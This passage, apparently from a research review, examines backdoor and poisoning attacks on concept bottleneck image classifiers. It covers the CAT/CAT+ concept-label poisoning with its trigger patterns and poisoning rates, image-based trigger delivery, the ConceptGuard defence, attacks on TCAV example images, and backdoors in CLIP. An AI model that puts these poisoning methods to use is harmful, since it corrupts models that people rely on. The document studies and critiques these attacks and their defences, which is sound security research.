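| 0.10 | 81.7%, radius 0.103 | 77.2%, radius 0.092 | 82.9%, radius 0.068 |
| 0.30 | 62.4%, radius 0.126 | 57.1%, radius 0.118 | 56.2%, radius 0.084 |

The bottleneck model has a larger radius than PixPNet in every row, but PixPNet is more accurate in two of the three. The two models' figures also come from different sets of pictures, because each set includes only those on which that model agreed with the ResNet. The radius is an average over correct answers only, so failing on difficult pictures can raise it.

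These results don't show whether concept bottleneck models or prototype networks resist tampering better. A fair test would give both the same encoder and the same real photographs, then attack the class and the explanation separately with methods adapted to each design. Until someone runs that test, the claim that concept bottleneck models are more resistant has no direct support from attacks on the image.

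## Tampering with the source of the concepts

An attacker can manipulate a concept bottleneck model by changing what it learns its concepts from, without touching the test image or the finished model. In the original design, the model learns them from concept labels. Lai, Yang and colleagues described a backdoor in concept bottleneck models in October 2024, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, and a journal version followed in April 2026, although Baniecki and Biecek wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet worked on such backdoors. Instead of concept labels, many newer models use example images, language models or CLIP, and an attacker could tamper with any of these.

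### Poisoned concept labels

In the attack by Lai and colleagues, the attacker picks a target class and a fixed pattern of values for some of the concepts (20 of the 116 used for the birds). In a small share of the training records, the attacker overwrites those concept labels with the pattern and changes the class label to the target, but leaves the images unchanged. The developer then trains the model on the altered data as usual. The researchers consider the attack realistic because developers often get concept labels from crowd workers.

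The trigger is the pattern of concept values. A model that has learned the backdoor should classify ordinary images normally but predict the target class when its concept scores contain the pattern. To test this, Lai and colleagues ran test images from other classes through the concept layer, overwrote the relevant scores with the pattern, and passed the edited scores to the class layer. The attack succeeded if the model predicted the target class.

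They trained the concept and class parts jointly, with a ResNet-50 encoder. The table shows results for the stronger of their two versions, CAT+, on the bird photographs and on AwA, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs.

| Training data poisoned | Birds: attack success | Birds: accuracy without trigger | Animals: attack success | Animals: accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.70% | – | 84.68% |
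| 2% | 77.65% | 80.26% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| 5% | 87.51% | 78.82% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| 10% | 93.01% | 75.53% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, accuracy on ordinary birds fell by five points, which a careful developer might notice. With 2% poisoned, accuracy fell by less than half a point, and the attack still worked more than three-quarters of the time.

These bird results are all for one target species, which was unusually easy to attack. Lai and colleagues also tried 49 other targets with 10% poisoning, and only one gave a higher success rate. Across all 50 targets, the success rate of CAT+ averaged 34%, ranging from 0.03% to 95.11%, and exceeded 50% for 18 of them. CAT, the simpler version of the attack, averaged 31%, so the advantage of CAT+ is much smaller on average than on the first target (93.01% against 59.28%).

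The attack would also be easy to find by counting the photographs in each species. The bird collection has about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. Poisoning 10% of them moves about 600 photographs into one species, which then has about twenty times as many as any other. Even poisoning 2% gives that species five times its normal number. To avoid this, an attacker would have to poison far fewer photographs, and the experiments don't test rates below 1%.

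### Where the backdoor forms

The poisoned photographs have nothing visible in common, so the concept layer can't learn a general rule for recognising them. The class layer can learn that the pattern of false concept labels indicates the target class. But in joint training its inputs are the concept layer's predicted scores, so they contain the pattern only if the concept layer has memorised which photographs carry the false labels.

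Under independent training, the class layer would instead learn directly from the poisoned concept labels. This scheme does the most to prevent leakage, but it may also be the most exposed to poisoning. Lai and colleagues describe only joint training, so nobody has tested this.

An attacker could instead combine false concept labels with a visible trigger, like the ones that Baniecki and Biecek used against PIP-Net. The concept layer could learn to recognise the trigger, and the attacker would only need to add it at test time. Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a concept bottleneck model, although it would be the closest comparison with the PIP-Net results.

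### Reaching the trigger through the image

A real attacker usually can't overwrite a running model's concept scores, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who could would hardly need a backdoor, because setting all the scores to describe a crow would make the model predict "crow" without one. The 93.01% figure therefore measures what the class layer has learned, not how often an attack would work in practice.

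For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a second network to alter each photograph so that the poisoned model's own concept layer would produce the pattern. This succeeded on 53.29% of the bird test photographs. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 6 in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and they describe the changes as largely imperceptible.

The experiment has no unpoisoned model for comparison, and small perturbations can also change the concepts and classes that unpoisoned models predict. If the same procedure sent 40% of an unpoisoned model's predictions to the target class, poisoning would account for only 13 of the 53 percentage points. The result therefore shows that an attacker can control a poisoned model through the image, but not that the poisoning helped.

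The direct test needs the same control. When Lai and colleagues used a pattern of randomly chosen concepts, the attack succeeded only 5.78% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so the choice of concepts matters a lot. One possible reason is that the deliberately chosen values already count as evidence for the target in an unpoisoned model. Overwriting that model's concept scores with those values would test this.

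The image attack also requires more access than the poisoning does. Lai and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter some training data but doesn't control the training. However, the network that alters the photographs had to learn from the finished model's concept scores. An attacker with that much access could try attacking the predicted class directly, without poisoning any training data.

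### Can people see the poisoning?

Lai and colleagues showed three computer vision experts 60 lists of concept values for birds, half of them poisoned, and asked them to pick out the poisoned ones. The experts' F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned lists found with the share of flagged lists that were poisoned, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. The researchers take these scores as evidence that the attack is stealthy.

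Flagging all 60 lists would score 0.667, so the best expert barely beat a useless strategy. With 30 lists of each kind, a score of 0.674 requires flagging at least 56. The score of 0.061 corresponds to finding one poisoned list and wrongly flagging two clean ones. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, did no better than the best expert, scoring between 0.605 and 0.652 in three attempts.

The experts couldn't recognise poisoning from the concept values. But they were told not to rely on the images or the class labels, although one said afterwards that he had looked at how the concepts related to the images. The claim that named concepts make backdoors easier to find depends on people comparing the names with the image, which this test mostly prevented. The participants were also experts in computer vision, not birds.

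The interviews after the test raise a problem for the claim. One expert said that there were too many concepts to keep track of and that many of the labels seemed wrong. This model used labels for each photograph, which contain many ordinary mistakes, and an attacker's false labels can be hard to distinguish from these. Labels assigned by species would make the same changes easier to find, since a single crow whose labels differed from every other crow's would stand out.

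Lai and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a standard tool for detecting backdoors, on a model poisoned with CAT. For each class, the tool searches for a small image pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it flags classes for which the pattern is unusually small. It flagged two classes, neither of which was the real target. This failure isn't surprising, because the training images contained no such pattern. A similar search over the 116 inputs to the class layer would be much easier than a search over pixels, and might find the backdoor.

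### The ConceptGuard defence

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups the concepts by the meaning of their names, so the colours of different body parts might end up together. It then trains a separate model on each group and predicts the class that gets the most votes. If the trigger concepts all fall into one group, only that group's model can learn the trigger pattern, and the others can outvote it.

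With 5% of the data poisoned, the defence cut the success rate of CAT+ from 89.68% to 17.16% on the bird dataset using four groups, and from 63.81% to 9.24% on the animal dataset using six. Without an attack, its accuracy on the bird dataset was 83.03%, compared with 81.65% for a single model.

The attack's success rate varies widely and unpredictably with the number of groups. On the animal dataset, CAT+ succeeded 5.36% of the time with four groups, 67.54% with five and 9.24% with six, so five groups were slightly worse than no defence. A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success rate, and so can't use it to choose the number of groups. Larger numbers look safer, since neither version of the attack succeeded more than 31% of the time on either dataset with seven to ten groups, but each group adds another model to train.

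ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Each trigger concept can corrupt at most one group, and each corrupted group can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up. Ignoring ties, the prediction can't change if the number of trigger concepts, t, satisfies

$$t \le \frac{N_1 - N_2}{2}$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. With four groups that all agree, the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts. The attack on the birds used 20, so the guarantee says nothing about the experiment. Covering 20 would take at least 40 groups, all voting for the same class.

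Another gap in the guarantee is that every group's model is trained on the false class labels of the poisoned records, even if the group has no trigger concepts. The separate bird models averaged 78.78% accuracy without an attack and about 74% with one, so the poisoning affected models that are supposed to count as clean in the vote.

These models also show strong signs of leakage. When trained on unpoisoned data, each identified between 77.61% and 81.34% of the birds using only its own group of concepts, whereas Saralajew and colleagues could identify only 37.5% from all the recorded labels for each photograph. Most of the information each model uses to identify species must therefore be in the exact scores rather than the listed concepts.

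The tests of ConceptGuard set the concept values directly, so they don't show whether it would stop an attack through the image. The 2026 version of the attack paper repeats some of the ConceptGuard results as a preliminary defence. No independent team seems to have tested the attack or the defence.

### Concepts from example images

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The method keeps the network's encoder fixed and needs concept labels only for a small set of example images, which can come from a different dataset.

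To define "stripes", they run 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the encoder. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of feature vectors. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary points in the direction in which features become more "striped", and researchers call it a concept activation vector. The concept score of a new image with features z is its projection onto this vector:

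$$p = \frac{z \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

Suppose the encoder produces only two features, one for stripes and one for dots. If a zebra image has the features (4, 1) and the example images give the "stripes" concept vector v = (1, 0), the zebra's "stripes" score is 4. The developer computes such scores for every training image, then fits a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from them, keeping the concept vectors fixed.

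On a skin lesion dataset, a model with only eight concepts nearly matched the original network (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 varied classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% because the available concepts couldn't separate the classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version that adds a second prediction, computed directly from the encoder's features, to the prediction from the concepts, which raised accuracy to 68.0%.

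The added part is a side channel, so an attacker could use it to change the predicted class without changing any displayed concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this part mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged, but they say it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

The post-hoc version without the added part keeps the bottleneck, but its training images have no concept labels, so training can't penalise wrong concept scores. The meaning of "stripes" depends entirely on about a hundred example images. An attacker who supplies different images changes what the model's scores measure, so this step resembles the projection step of ProtoViT. Baniecki and Biecek's claim that concept bottleneck models "cannot be fooled" by replaced prototypes relies on a strict training regime that post-hoc models don't have.

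### Concepts from language models and CLIP

A post-hoc model can also be built without example images if its encoder is the image half of CLIP. CLIP's text half turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector in the same feature space, and the developer uses this as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers". This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%, but they warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised medical concepts such as "blue whitish veils".

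Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the choice of concepts as well, using a method that works with any encoder. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories. They then filter out concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or another concept, or apparently absent from the training images.

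Next, CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase, and these scores take the place of human labels. The developer trains the concept layer so that each output rises and falls across the training images in the same way as CLIP's score for that phrase. For one concept, let q be the list of the model's scores for all the images, and r the list of CLIP's scores. After rescaling both lists to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximises

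$$\text{sim}(q, r) = \frac{q^3 \cdot r^3}{\|q^3\| \, \|r^3\|}$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the average counts 27 times as much as one that is a single standard deviation above it, so the match depends mostly on images that score unusually high or low. The developer drops any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, then fits a class layer with about 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

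The method reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet and 74.31% on the birds, where the standard network reached 76.70%. Oikarinen and colleagues say it was the first concept bottleneck model to work at ImageNet's scale. But the final check only measures whether the model's concept scores match CLIP's. If CLIP gives "tail" a high score on photographs of a cat's face, a model that copies the mistake still passes the check.

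Tapli and colleagues describe two other methods, LaBo and LM4CV, that get concepts from a language model. In all of these methods, someone could change what the bottleneck model displays by altering the prompts, the phrases, the filters or CLIP.

Some recent methods find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network's features, then has multimodal models summarise and score them. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. It adds patterns to the bottleneck one by one, choosing those that best explain the remaining differences between the bottleneck's predictions and an ordinary classifier's. An automated system names the patterns only after selection.

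Under this approach, tampering with the names can't affect accuracy, because the class layer never uses them. Someone could name a pattern for hospital markings "bone spur", and every prediction would stay the same. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is practical because their method selects only a few dozen patterns rather than thousands. They also point out that even a well-named concept may influence the prediction for the wrong reason.

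### What concept embedding models change

Concept embedding models keep the human labels, but for each concept the class layer receives a mixture of a "present" vector v⁺ and an "absent" vector v⁻, weighted by the concept's probability p:

$$v = p \, v^{+}(x) + (1-p) \, v^{-}(x)$$

The labels train p, so an auditor can check whether the displayed probabilities are right. But the vectors also depend on the image x, and there are no labels for what they should contain. If "black wing" has a probability of 1 both with and without a trigger, the class layer receives v⁺(x) each time, but the trigger could change this vector without changing the displayed probability.

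Correcting a concept wouldn't remove the trigger's influence either. If a user sets p to 1, the class layer still gets a vector computed from the image that contains the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek name concept embeddings as a possible target, and changing the prediction without changing the displayed concepts seems easier in this design than in a model with a single score per concept. Nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack.

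| | Human labels for the training images | A person chooses the concepts | Class depends only on the displayed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-hoc, with example images | No, only for the examples | Usually | Yes |
| Post-hoc, hybrid | No, only for the examples | Usually | No |
| Label-free | No | No, a language model does | Yes |
| Concept embedding | Yes | Yes | No |

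A developer can recover part of the first safeguard by having people label a few hundred test images. Comparing these labels with the model's concept scores would reveal a concept whose score doesn't match its name, though it wouldn't restore the effect of labels on training. CLIP-based scores have no natural cutoff between "present" and "absent", so the test should measure whether images with the concept score higher than images without it.

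### An attack on the example images

Concepts defined by example images were a known weak point before most of these models existed. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) attacked two tools that explain ordinary networks. One of them, TCAV, uses the same kind of concept vector as post-hoc models. It measures how much the score for a class such as "zebra" would rise if the image's features moved in the direction of a concept such as "striped".

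Small changes to the example images, of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, made the network's features for them resemble those of other images. In one layer of the network, this cut the measured importance of stripes for recognising zebras from 0.69 to 0.29, while random noise cut it only to 0.61. Another experiment made corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs. Changes computed for one network also worked on two others in most of the layers tested.

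Brown and Kvinge call the example images a single point of failure, because researchers collect a small set once and reuse it many times. TCAV only explains a network, so the attack changed the explanation but not the predictions. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the class layer computes its prediction from the affected concept scores, so the attack could change the prediction too.

The effect would depend on whether the tampering happens before or after the class layer is fitted. If altered example images turn the "stripes" vector from (1, 0) into (0, 1), it measures dots, and the "stripes" score of the zebra with features (4, 1) drops from 4 to 1. A class layer that was already fitted will probably make more mistakes. If the developer fits the class layer afterwards, it can learn weights that suit the new scores. With many concepts, it may lose little accuracy, since Tapli and colleagues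 found that linear models of this kind did well even when the concepts were random strings. The result would resemble the bird classifier with car prototypes, but with a misleading word instead of a misleading picture.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on a concept bottleneck model in 2025 or 2026, but two related papers describe attacks on other systems. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck layer to plant a backdoor in a model that answers in text, but the finished model doesn't contain that layer. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) targets CLIP, which many concept bottleneck models now depend on.

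A backdoor in CLIP wouldn't affect all of these models equally. A post-hoc model with text-based concepts uses CLIP's image encoder for every prediction, so a trigger in the photograph could change its scores directly. A label-free model may use a different encoder and need CLIP only to score the training images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the concept layer can't learn the response to it. A developer who can't verify a downloaded copy of CLIP would be safer using it only during training, on images from a trusted source.
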